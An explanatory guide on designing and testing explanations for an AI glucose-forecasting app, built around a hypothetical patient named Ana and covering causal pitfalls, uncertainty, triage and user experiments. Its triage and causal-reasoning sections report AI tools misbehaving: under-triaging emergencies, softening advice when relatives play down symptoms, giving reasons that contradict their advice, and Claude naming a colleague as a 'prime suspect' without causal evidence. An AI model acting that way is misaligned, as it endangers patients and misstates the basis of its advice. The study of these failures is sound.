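Ana will probably read "because" as a statement about her body, and a reason can be faithful to the model but wrong about her body. In *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023) trained two forecasting models on six weeks of data from one person with type 1 diabetes. Their typical errors half an hour ahead were almost the same, at 21.4 and 21.7 mg/dL, but the slightly more accurate model had learned that insulin raises glucose, when in fact it lowers it. People take insulin with meals, and glucose rises after meals, so insulin and rising glucose occur together in the data. A faithful explanation of that model's forecast could have been "Your forecast is high because you took insulin."

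Feature attribution revealed the mistake. The researchers then simulated using each model to recommend corrective insulin doses after five meals. The faulty model recommended none. With the other model, the share of time in the target range rose from 61% to 81%. The problem has persisted with more data. Isaac and Patel used records from 497 people, and their model still predicted that small doses of insulin would raise glucose at first. They warn readers not to treat that result as an effect of insulin.

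The same thing can happen with Ana's walk. Suppose walking lowers the peak by 10 mg/dL, but in the training data, three-quarters of the walks follow small dinners and three-quarters of the evenings without a walk have large ones.

| | Average peak without a walk (mg/dL) | Average peak with a walk (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| Large dinner | 200 | 190 |
| Small dinner | 166 | 156 |
| All dinners | 191.5 | 164.5 |

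The overall difference is 27, which is the reduction Ana's app shows her. If the model has no reliable record of dinner size, it will attribute all 27 to the walk. Ana's real peak after eating all the rice and walking would then be about 195, not 178, and her chance of staying below 180 would be about 23% instead of 54%.

Recording dinner size would solve this problem, but people who walk may also differ in ways that nobody records. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) explains when an input's effect on a model's prediction can be taken as its effect in real life, and warns of the risk from unobserved variables. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states that standard attribution methods do not measure causes and that causal claims require a separate causal model.

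Some tools explain their advice in causal terms even when their data can't establish causes. The dietary system in *Personalized Causal Graph Reasoning for LLMs* (2025) uses a causal graph for each person and instructs a language model to explain the causal reasoning before it recommends a food. Its case study used meal, glucose and activity records from 34 people. Such records can suggest causes worth testing, but instructing a model to explain causes doesn't provide evidence for them. Timmerman Report's *The Narrative Machine* (2026) mentions an engineer who gave Claude his calendar and heart-rate data and asked which colleague was causing him stress. Claude named a "prime suspect", but the data can't show whether that colleague was stressful or just attended the meetings before deadlines.

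Readers infer causes themselves, so leaving out the word "because" doesn't solve the problem. In a study of explanations for decisions about applicants, *Explanation Navigator* (2026) found that four participants took the size and direction of an input's contribution as a guide to how they should change that input. Ana could misread her attribution for rice in the same way. The evidence a maker needs for a sentence therefore depends on what the sentence will lead Ana to believe.

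| Sentence | What it claims | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Your forecast is high mainly because of the rice." | The rice drove the calculation. | A test that changes the portion and reruns the forecast |
| "You usually go above 180 after dinners with rice." | Rice and high peaks go together in her records. | A count of all her similar dinners |
| "A walk after eating can lower your peak." | Walking has this effect in people like her. | Trials that assigned people to walk or not |
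| "A 15-minute walk will lower your peak by 27." | Walking has an effect of this size on her. | Trials that support the size, or a trial on Ana herself |

To check general claims about walking, a maker could start with published trials. *Personal Care Utility* (2026) cites a 2023 meta-analysis on walking and meals, which combines the results of several studies. The maker still has to check whether the participants had type 2 diabetes, what they ate and how long they walked.

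Ana could also run a small trial on herself if her care team agreed that walking after dinner was safe with her drugs. On each evening with rice, the app would choose at random whether to suggest a walk. If her peaks vary by about 20 from evening to evening, she would need about nine dinners of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 27. That would take just over a month at her current eight rice dinners a fortnight. Detecting an effect of 10 would take about 63 dinners of each kind, or more than seven months. Until she has results, the app should say no more than "may lower your peak" and should present its odds for the walk with the same caution.

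### Telling users what is missing or wrong

A glucose forecast can be based partly on estimated readings. When a sensor stops sending data, Isaac and Patel's system fills gaps of up to 15 minutes with a straight line and gaps of up to 30 minutes by repeating the last reading. This is reasonable, but if glucose is rising by 2 mg/dL a minute, a reading repeated for half an hour ends up 60 mg/dL too low. The patient most needs to know this, and an explanation that says only "based on your recent glucose" would leave it out.

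Patients often get even less information. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, describe chatbots in Ghana that assess symptoms by phone and advise people whether to seek care. Users may have no way of knowing that an AI is assessing them, how confident it is, what it lacks or how to challenge the result. For some of them, the chatbot may be the first and only source of advice before they decide whether to see anyone. Ana's app could cover these points as follows:

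| What to disclose | What Ana might read |
|---|---|
| Data missing tonight | "Your sensor sent no readings from 6:10 to 6:35, so the app estimated them." |
| Data nobody has confirmed | "The app identified the rice from your photo." |
| Data that may be out of date | "Your medication list is from March." |
| Things the forecast never uses | "Alcohol, illness and changes in medication are not included." |
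| The people behind the model | "Most of the people whose data trained this forecast used insulin pumps. It may be less accurate for you." |
| Who checks the advice | "No clinician has checked this message. Tap here to report a mistake." |

The fifth row matters because many glucose datasets come from a narrow group. In Isaac and Patel's data, everyone had type 1 diabetes, 82% used an insulin pump, 91% were white and the average age was 37. If a tool were trained only on such records, we would need evidence that it worked for someone like Ana.

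Ana can't read all six lines before dinner. The maker can choose which to show by rerunning the forecast with every plausible value of the missing input, the same method that tests faithfulness. Suppose Ana's glucose before dinner could be anywhere from 110 to 170, and the forecast then ranges from 172 to 205. The advice depends on the missing reading, so the app should ask her for a finger-prick test or show no forecast. If the forecast ranges only from 195 to 215, the advice stays the same, and the app can mention the missing reading behind the "Why?" button. The app should also never present an estimated value as a reason. If it fills in a missing night with her average sleep, the message shouldn't mention sleep.

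### Saying how sure the forecast is

The app could tell Ana in several ways that she has a 54% chance of staying below 180 if she walks.

| Form | What Ana might read about the walk | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | "Peak 178, target below 180" | It hides a 46% chance of missing the target. |
| Word | "You will probably stay below 180." | It is too strong for 54%, and readers differ on what "probably" means. |
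| Range | "Your peak will most likely be between 152 and 204." | This is right 8 times in 10, but Ana has to work out what it means for her target. |
| Percentage | "You have a 54% chance of staying below 180." | It looks more exact than the forecast is. |
| Count | "On 10 evenings like this, you would stay below 180 about 5 times." | It takes longer to read. |

Describing a chance in words alone is the riskiest choice. European medicine leaflets use "common" for side effects that occur in 1 to 10 of every 100 users, and patients who see only the word tend to guess a much higher risk. Percentages can also mislead, because readers may not know what they count. Some people take a 30% chance of rain to mean rain over 30% of the area or for 30% of the day. Wording such as "on 10 evenings like this" makes this clear. Research on official statistics suggests that giving a numerical range reduces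 trust only a little, while vague statements of doubt reduce it more. But this evidence comes from leaflets, weather reports and statistics rather than dinner advice, and the patient studies described earlier did not compare these forms. A sensible starting point for Ana is a count with a plain phrase, such as "about an even chance", and a rule that the app writes "probably" only for chances of at least 2 in 3.

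The odds also have to be right. A "typical error of 20" can mean either the standard deviation or the average size of the error. In Ana's case it is the standard deviation, which gives her an 11% chance of staying below 180 with all the rice. If it were the average size, the standard deviation of a bell curve would be about 25 and her chance would be 16%. Real errors may not follow a bell curve. In Isaac and Patel's three-hour forecasts, the average error was 27 mg/dL, while the root mean square error, which gives large misses more weight, was 39. With the same average error, a bell curve would have a root mean square error of about 34, so large misses were more frequent than on a bell curve. The maker should check the odds against results. Of 100 messages that give odds of "about 7 in 10", between about 61 and 79 should come true.

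Comparisons between Ana's options may be more reliable than the odds for each. If the app has underestimated the carbohydrates in her sauce, all three glucose forecasts will be too low, but eating half the rice will still raise her glucose less than eating all of it. The app can therefore make a firmer claim about which portion will keep her glucose lower than about whether either portion will keep it below 180.

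Uncertainty matters most when glucose is falling. Isaac and Patel compared two alarms that predict lows half an hour ahead. The alarm based on the middle forecast caught 19% of them. The alarm based on a more cautious forecast, a value that glucose should fall below only one time in ten, caught 72%. The cautious alarm gave no warning 95% of the time when no low was coming, but glucose was below 70 only about 3% of the time in that group, so about two in three of its warnings would be false. That is acceptable if she responds by checking her glucose and eating some sugar, but it would be far too many if each warning sent her to hospital.

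### Disclaimers and links to sources

Ana can't tell from "This is not medical advice" which part of the message might be wrong. FDA has noted that such a line may not make the advice any less directive. General warnings may not protect people either. Flawed recommendations misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial despite their training on AI, and one line at the bottom of a screen is unlikely to work better than that training. A traffic light beside each recommendation helped physicians in the follow-up trial, perhaps because they could see which recommendations to doubt. "This forecast isn't reliable if you have been drinking" works in the same way, because Ana knows whether it applies to her.

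Patients ask for sources, and a link to a diabetes guideline can support a general claim such as "walking after meals helps", but not tonight's 178, which no guideline contains. A link can also make the whole message look as if someone had checked it. Before release, a person should open each link and confirm that the page exists, supports the sentence and applies to the reader. A guideline on very-low-carbohydrate diets, for example, may exclude people with kidney disease. The message itself should state such exceptions, because few people will follow the link, just as few novices in the heart-risk study checked the charts.

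### Advising people to seek care

AI health advice can cause harm by sending too many people to a doctor as well as too few. Hall Render reports that FDA is considering both kinds of error. Sending too few delays care that people need, while sending too many causes unnecessary appointments and anxiety and, over time, makes people trust the advice less.

A single tool can both understate and overstate urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, this was the tool's first independent safety evaluation. The tool recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but recommended too little urgency in 52% of all emergencies. The American Academy of Family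 Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that it also recommended too much urgency in 65% of non-urgent cases.

One of the missed emergencies was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The tool advised patients with this condition to get checked within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that when family or friends in the case played down the symptoms, the odds of a changed recommendation rose nearly twelvefold in borderline cases, mostly towards less urgent care. This fits Afolabi and colleagues' findings on planted hints. In cases involving suicidal thoughts, the tool showed messages about crisis help more often when the patient described no specific method than when they described one.

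The tool's explanation was sometimes more accurate than its advice. DHInsights reports a case in which a patient had signs of early respiratory failure, and the tool described the danger correctly but advised waiting. A maker can check for such contradictions by showing a clinician the tool's reasons without its recommendation and asking what they would advise. If the clinician would send the patient to hospital, the stated reasons can't be what led the tool to recommend waiting.

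Newer models did better on a narrower set of questions. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on breathing problems. The models recommended too little urgency in 5%, 9% and 13% of answers respectively, and too much in 5% to 7%. In high-risk cases, they recommended too little in 8%, 16% and 22%. Answers also need to tell patients when to seek further help. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, between 50% and 73% of chatbots' answers to high-risk questions gave complete advice on this.

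Written cases can't show what people do with the advice. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that the decisive test is triage in real situations, where clinicians still do better. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage (too little urgency) rates of 2% to 17% and over-triage (too much urgency) rates of 8% to 29%. No study in the review reported a serious adverse event due to the AI, though studies of a few hundred assessments could easily miss a rare one. In one study, 60% of the people the tool advised to seek more care than they needed intended to follow the advice. In another, 53% of those the tool classed as emergencies made no emergency visit within 48 hours.

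Ana's clinicians should therefore set a few clear triggers and say how quickly she needs to act on each. A rule to call the clinic after every peak above 180 would have produced nine calls in her last 14 dinners, and she would soon have ignored it. For emergencies, the app could use a fixed text:

> Get emergency help now if you are vomiting, breathing unusually fast, confused or very drowsy, even if your glucose forecast looks normal.

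The app should show this text before any reasons whenever Ana enters one of these symptoms or her glucose passes the emergency limit in her care plan. The text should stay the same even if she adds that her sister thinks it's nothing.

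## Testing explanations with users

An explanation can be true, well timed and open about its limits, and Ana may still misread it or follow bad advice because of it. Makers can find this out only by testing with users. Four kinds of test make sense, in this order:

1. A few people read the explanation and say in their own words what it means.
2. A larger group makes decisions in a controlled experiment, where some of the advice is wrong on purpose.
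3. People use the app for their own dinners in a field trial.
4. After launch, the maker monitors what users do, and repeats the earlier tests when the model or the wording changes.

It is safer to run an experiment before a field trial. An experiment can include wrong advice because participants don't eat or exercise based on it. People in a field trial may act on the app's advice, so the maker needs to know beforehand how they respond to its mistakes.

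### What to measure

| Measure | How to take it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings, such as agreement from 1 to 5 with "This explanation helped me" | Whether the person understood it or chose well |
| Trust | Ratings of statements such as "I trust this app to forecast my glucose" | Whether the app deserves that trust |
| Understanding | Questions with right answers, such as which input decided the advice or what the app would suggest for another dinner | Whether people use what they understood when they decide |
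| Appropriate reliance | Counts of how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice | What they would do at their own table, or after months of use |
| Learning | Tests without the app, before and after using it | Whether the knowledge lasts, unless the maker tests again weeks later |
| Behaviour | Photos, sensor readings and step counts from daily use | Whether the choice was right, or whether the explanation caused it |
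| Health outcome | Time in the target range, number of lows, or A1C after three months or more | Which part of the app produced the change, unless only the explanation differed between the groups |

Researchers mostly use the measures at the top of this table. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) analysed 82 user studies, of which 29 looked at trust, 27 at usefulness, 24 at whether users understood how the model behaved, and 23 at how well people did the task with the system's help. Only two looked at reliance. The review's list of everything the studies measured does not include learning or health outcomes.

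The people in these studies were rarely like Ana. Medically trained people took part in 75 of the 82 studies, and only three tested how people with a particular condition dealt with explanations. The review also left out food recommendations for people without a specific condition, general advice on changing habits, and studies that used a simulated AI, so it excludes most of the experiments closest to Ana's dinner.

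### Why ratings mislead

Ratings are easy to collect, but the explanation people like best may not be the one that helps them most. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. People looked at photos of food and decided whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI suggested an answer, which was right for three-quarters of the meals. For half of the meals it showed four plates that it classed as similar, and for the other half it listed the main ingredients it had recognised. The 65 people in the main group saw both kinds of explanation.

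| | Four similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| People who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted and preferred the ingredient list, but they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with it than with example photos. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which is easy to see beside four photos of fries. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that checking a list took more effort, so people went along with the AI. Because the AI was usually right, this difference did not show in overall accuracy, which was about the same for both kinds of explanation. People given explanations answered 74% of the questions correctly, while accepting every AI suggestion would have scored 75%.

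In a separate experiment, 183 people saw the same kinds of explanation but had to guess what the AI would decide. This time participants trusted the similar plates more, and 62% preferred them. Guessing the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation in a way that deciding about a meal does not. Asking people to predict the app's advice, as the previous section suggested, works for exposing misleading reasons, but makers can't use it to find out which explanation leads to better decisions.

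#### Feeling informed and being informed

Ratings of understanding have the same weakness. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) asked healthy Dutch volunteers to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose a higher or lower insulin dose than usual. A fictitious system advised them based on factors such as planned exercise, alcohol and sleep. One group got rule-based explanations, which gave, for example, the temperature that would have changed the advice. Another got example-based explanations, which described one similar day when the same advice had proved right and one different day when other advice had proved right. A third group got only the advice.

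In the first of two experiments, 45 people practised on 18 situations, then predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that decided it. The rules helped people name the deciding factor, although people without explanations already named it correctly nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved predictions of the advice.

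People who had read the rules also felt they understood the system better. But across all participants, the feeling of understanding had no significant correlation with either measured score (−0.01 for predicting the advice and 0.19 for naming the factor). Participants' answers to the eight rating questions were closely consistent with one another. This shows only that the questions measured the same thing, in this case the feeling of understanding, though researchers usually take such consistency as a sign of a good scale.

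Trust ratings do better, but not well enough to replace counting how often people follow the AI's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI did follow it more often, but the correlation was 0.43, which accounts for only 18% of the variation. People who checked the underlying evidence tended to report less trust, and one said they had to check the claims because they didn't trust the system. A developer who tried to maximise trust ratings could discourage the checking that protects people.

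### Comprehension with a few people

The first test needs no statistics. Five people from the app's intended audience read Ana's dinner text and answer questions about it, the maker fixes what they misread, and another five read the new version. A misreading that affects one reader in three has an 87% chance of turning up among five people. The questions should have right answers:

- What would you do now?
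- Which choice gives you the better chance of staying below 180?
- When would you ignore this forecast?
- You feel shaky during the walk. What do you do?

This test might catch at least one phrase in Ana's text, which says that if she eats all the rice and then walks, her chance of staying below 180 is "about even". Someone could take this to mean that the walk makes no difference, when it raises her chance from about 1 in 10. The designers may not notice that the short version leaves out the 1 in 10 figure, because they already know it.

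Small tests can also reveal what is missing. Before running the large experiment in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) tried out a simulated symptom checker on 11 people. In interviews, participants expected information about the illness and a "safety net", meaning advice on what to do if the symptoms persist or get worse, so the researchers added both.

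Asking people to think aloud while they use the app is useful for finding confusing words, but not for choosing between two designs. When Buçinca and colleagues asked 11 people to think aloud during the meal decisions, eight preferred the similar plates, unlike the majority in the main experiment. Talking about the explanations probably made participants study them more closely than they otherwise would have.

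### An experiment that includes wrong advice

An explanation that everyone understands may still persuade people to follow wrong advice. The second experiment by van der Waa and colleagues tested this with 45 new volunteers. The system's advice was right two-thirds of the time. During practice, volunteers found out after each decision whether they had been correct. They then made 30 more decisions with the advice shown.

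Both kinds of explanation made people follow the insulin advice significantly more often than people who saw the advice alone, but neither significantly increased the number of correct decisions. Because there were only two options, people must have followed about as much extra wrong advice as extra right advice. The explanations improved one part of understanding, but there is no good evidence that they improved decisions. The numbers were small, though, and real patients would have experience that these volunteers lacked.

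An experiment without wrong advice can't detect this problem at all. In the main study by Woodcock and colleagues, 750 healthy people in the United Kingdom watched a three-minute video of a chatbot that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head. The chatbot gave one of four endings:

| Ending | What the chatbot said about migraine |
|---|---|
| Main symptoms | The headache came on slowly and the person felt nauseous. |
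| Other patients | 8,217 people with these symptoms had received this diagnosis. |
| Counterfactual explanation | Without the nausea, it would have suggested a tension headache. |
| No explanation | Nothing |

The viewers then answered 12 questions about faith in the system, willingness to act on the explanation, satisfaction and comprehension. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to trust for either illness, though the result for temporal arteritis was borderline (p = 0.09). The illness mattered more, since trust differed significantly between migraine and temporal arteritis for three of the four endings.

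Comments from 195 viewers suggest a reason. Fifty-nine of them feared that the chatbot had missed something more serious, and none of the endings ruled out other illnesses the viewer might have had in mind.

Woodcock and colleagues also conclude that symptom checkers are not subject to automation bias, the tendency to believe a computer because it is a computer. They point out that only 58% of viewers in the migraine group, and 71% in the other group, agreed that the patient should follow the advice. But a doctor had checked the materials for accuracy, so the figures show some reluctance to follow good advice and do not show whether the same people would have resisted bad advice.

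#### Setting up the experiment for Ana's app

The participants should be people with type 2 diabetes, including some who struggle with health information. Each sees five dinners, with a photo, glucose reading and forecast for each, and decides what to do about them. They don't eat these dinners, and the researchers tell them afterwards which advice was wrong. The wrong advice should contain mistakes the app really makes, such as taking cauliflower for rice or ignoring two glasses of wine. Participants might easily reject an absurd mistake that the app would never make, and the result would look better than it should.

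The test needs three groups, one that gets no advice, one that gets the forecast and options without reasons, and one that gets the full explanation. The first group is needed to show whether the app helps at all, which it may not. A review of 106 experiments, cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), found that people working with an AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone.

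Mishra and colleagues also show how to isolate the effect of a single element on the screen. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that assessed the photos and the specifications. Some participants saw the two assessments separately. The AI was right 75% of the time whether the two agreed or conflicted, so agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. People still followed the advice more often when they saw that the assessments agreed, and seeing a conflict didn't change their decisions. Written explanations also made people follow the advice more often, whether or not it was right. A line in Ana's app such as "Your photo and your meal history both suggest rice" might also make people follow the advice more often, and a maker could test it the same way.

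#### Counting reliance

Measuring appropriate reliance requires two scores, one for accepting right advice and one for rejecting wrong advice, because a person who accepts everything gets 100% on the first and zero on the second. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, over-reliance or under-reliance (rejecting right advice), and found that researchers still disagree about how to score them.

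People sometimes agree with the app without having relied on it. If Ana had already decided to halve the rice, the app's suggestion changed nothing. To account for this, 20 of the 22 studies asked people for their own decision first and then let them revise it. In *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, a randomised trial, 494 Americans judged how urgently a fictitious patient needed care. A mock symptom checker then always contradicted them, so that any change of mind could be attributed to the advice.

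Asking people for their own answer first would make Ana's app look safer than the version they would actually use, because it is one of the think-first designs that made people less likely to follow wrong advice in the carbohydrate experiment. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes an alternative that compares people who got advice with people who didn't. Suppose the app wrongly recommends a walk after a cauliflower dinner. If 30% of people would walk without advice, the advice could change what the other 70% do. If 65% walk after seeing the advice, it has changed 35 of those 70, so the acceptance rate is 50%.

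### An invented trial

The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is close to the results of these experiments. In this example, an app's advice is right 80% of the time. A user decides correctly by accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| People accept right advice | 75% | 90% |
| People accept wrong advice | 50% | 75% |
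| Correct decisions | 70% | 77% |
| Average cost per decision | 1.20 | 1.58 |

Correct decisions rise from 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 70% to 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 77%. A maker who reported only this figure would make the explanations look like a success, even though people now reject only 25% of wrong advice, down from 50%. People have also become worse at telling right advice from wrong, because the gap between how often they accept each has shrunk from 25 points to 15.

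The last row applies if following wrong advice does ten times as much harm as ignoring right advice. Without explanations, the average harm is 0.2 × 0.50 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 1.20. With them, it is 0.2 × 0.75 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.10 × 1 = 1.58. Per 100 decisions, the explanations lead people to accept right advice 12 more times and wrong advice 5 more times. They are therefore worth having only if following wrong advice does less than 12/5 = 2.4 times as much harm as ignoring right advice.

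Under the same costs, the app itself has a bigger problem. Someone who ignored all of its advice would have an average cost of 0.80, entirely from missing right advice, which is lower than either group's average. At a cost ratio of ten to one, following all of the advice is better than ignoring it all only if the app is right more than 10/11 of the time, or about 91%. An explanation could make up for that only if it helped people spot the app's mistakes.

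The weights depend on the advice. Ana's clinicians might give a needless walk a weight of ten, because with her drug it could push her glucose too low. Needlessly leaving some rice might get a weight of one, unless she has already taken insulin for the full meal. The app would then need separate results for walks and for portions.

### How many people the experiment needs

The halving in the invented trial would be easy to detect, with about 55 people per group. A smaller loss could still do harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

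*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

If each person sees one piece of wrong advice, detecting a fall in its rejection rate from 50% to 40% takes 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 people per group. Their responses to the right advice they also see don't count toward this measurement.

| Study | People in total | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Tao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *User Trust Towards an AI-Assisted Healthcare Decision Support System* | 20 | 20, who all saw every format |
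| van der Waa and colleagues, second experiment | 45 | 15 |
| Buçinca and colleagues, meal decisions | 102 | 65 with explanations, 19 with advice only, 18 without AI |
| Mishra and colleagues | 240 | About 60 |
| Woodcock and colleagues | 750 | About 94 for each illness and ending |

The studies reviewed by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues had an average of 34.5 participants, and about half of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. If a study showed one piece of wrong advice to each person in two groups of 17, it could reliably detect a difference in the share who followed the advice only if that difference was at least as large as 50% in one group and about 10% in the other.

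Showing each person several mistakes reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because someone who misses one mistake is likely to miss others. If each person sees four, and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.3, a group needs 385 × (1 + 3 × 0.3) / 4, or about 183 people. Most studies in the table gained precision by repeating the task. However, people who keep seeing mistakes become suspicious, so an app that is right 80% of the time shouldn't be wrong half the time in the test.

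Makers can also read too much into a small study that finds no significant difference. In a study by Tao and colleagues, 20 students decided whether to accept advice on drug doses. The students trusted counterfactual explanations more than plain prose (5.6 against 5.0 out of 7) and complied with the advice more often when they saw them (84% against 73%), but overall the format had no significant effect on compliance. With 20 people, that could mean no effect or a large one. The study also didn't separate compliance with right advice from compliance with wrong advice, so even a significant result would not have shown which format was safer.

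### The field trial

People in an experiment have time and nothing at stake, whereas Ana at home is hungry, has read a similar message on Monday and will live with the result. A field trial should give everyone the same forecasts, options, odds and warnings, but give the reasons to only half of the participants. Unlike the Twin Health trial, this isolates the effect of a single element, the reasons. The maker should assign a version to each person, not to each dinner, because a reason that Ana reads on Monday can still influence her on Thursday.

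The maker can't plant wrong advice in a field trial, but the app will make mistakes of its own. Dietitians who don't know which version each person had can later mark the dinner photos that the app misread. The maker can then measure how often people followed advice based on a misread photo. If Ana taps to say that the plate isn't rice, that counts as rejecting the advice.

Such mistakes may be rare. If the app misreads 5% of dinners, each group would need to record 7,700 dinners to include 385 misread ones, which is two weeks of dinners from 550 people. Comparing glucose peaks would need less checking, but it wouldn't reveal over-reliance. If Ana follows the app's mistaken advice to halve a portion of cauliflower and stays below 180, her record looks like a success for the app.

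The trial should last long enough for the novelty to wear off, and the analysis should include people who stop using the app. As in the restaurant trial, those who stay to the end are probably the most motivated, so counting only them would favour whichever version drove away more of the doubtful users.

Measuring health outcomes takes more people and more time. If A1C varies between people with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and the explanations lower it by 0.2 points, a trial needs about 390 people per group for three months or longer. Explanations alone would probably have a smaller effect, so a trial that finds no change in A1C would provide little evidence about whether they work. Safety outcomes are even harder to measure. If nobody has seriously low blood sugar after 300 suggested walks, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100.

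### Monitoring after launch and after updates

After launch, the maker can keep checking a sample of photos. Suppose the field trial showed that people follow the advice on 30% of misread dinners, and dietitians who check 1,200 photos a month find 60 such dinners. People would then follow the advice on 18 of the 60 on average. If they followed it on 26 or more, the maker should investigate, because chance alone would produce a count that high in only about one month in 50. Small changes would take longer to detect than large ones.

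Other signs are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If fewer users correct the app when it asks "Is this rice?", the app may be reading photos better, or users may have stopped checking. If they accept advice within a second of opening it, they are probably no longer reading the warnings. A clinician should review each case of low blood sugar after a suggested walk and each mistake that users report, because more people could be harmed while the maker waits for a trend. The maker should look at all of these signs separately for older users, new users and people with low health literacy, since an average can hide a problem in one group.

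An update can make an app more accurate but less safe. Suppose the current version is right 80% of the time, and users reject half of its mistakes because they have learned to check for cauliflower. They follow 10 pieces of wrong advice per 100. A new version is right 85% of the time, but its remaining mistakes involve sugar in sauces, which users cannot see. If they reject only a quarter of these mistakes, they follow 15 × 0.75, or about 11, pieces of wrong advice per 100.

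| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Wording or layout | The comprehension test, and the experiment if the text gives a new kind of reason |
| The language model that writes the text | The checks without users from the previous section, then the comprehension test on a sample of new messages |
| The forecasting model or photo reader | The checks without users, then the experiment with the new version's own mistakes |

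If another company supplies the language model, the maker should lock the version it uses so that the wording doesn't change without a test. It can also release each update to a small share of users first and compare their counts with everyone else's.

### Pass criteria for Ana's app

The maker should write down what counts as a pass before seeing any results. Otherwise, someone who has spent a year on an explanation may be tempted to pick a measure on which it did well, such as the one that rose from 70% to 77% in the invented trial. Mishra and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses, design and analysis plan before the experiment, and a maker can do the same.

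The maker should have to show that adding reasons causes at most a small drop in how often users reject wrong advice. Finding "no significant difference" is not enough, because small studies produce that result most easily. With 400 people per group and a rejection rate around 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 7 percentage points either way. To rule out a drop of 10 points, the maker would therefore need an observed drop of no more than about 3 points.

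| Test | What Ana's app must achieve |
|---|---|
| Comprehension, in rounds of five | Two rounds in a row in which nobody misreads a warning or takes away an instruction that could harm them |
| Experiment, 400 people per group, wrong advice | The confidence interval rules out a fall of 10 points or more in rejecting wrong advice, compared with the version without reasons |
| Experiment, cost | With the clinicians' weights, the average cost is no higher than with advice alone or with no advice |
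| Experiment, subgroups of 100 | No subgroup rejects wrong advice less often by more than 15 points |
| Field trial, 550 people per group for eight weeks, photos checked in the last two | The confidence interval rules out a rise of 10 points or more in following advice on misread dinners |
| Field trial, safety | No more lows after suggested walks than in the comparison group; any low that requires another person's help pauses the trial until clinicians have reviewed it |
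| Monitoring | Fewer than 26 of 60 misread dinners followed in any month |

The thresholds are judgements, so Ana's clinicians and some patients should help to set them. The criterion that weighs the two kinds of error is strictest for dangerous advice. Suppose an app is right 80% of the time and accepting wrong advice counts ten times as much as rejecting right advice. For each percentage point by which the reasons lower the rejection of wrong advice, they must then raise the acceptance of right advice by 2.5 points. The subgroup limit is loose because 100 people give only a rough estimate. Even if the reasons changed nothing, at least one of four subgroups would fail about 7% of the time, so the maker should repeat the experiment with more people from any subgroup that fails.

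The table leaves out satisfaction and trust because a high rating must not make up for a failed criterion. The maker should still measure both, because people stop using an app they dislike. The plan should also cover what happens after a failure. If the version with reasons fails and the version without them passes, Ana gets the photo check, the options with their odds, and the warnings. The sentence about the rice is left out until a new version passes.
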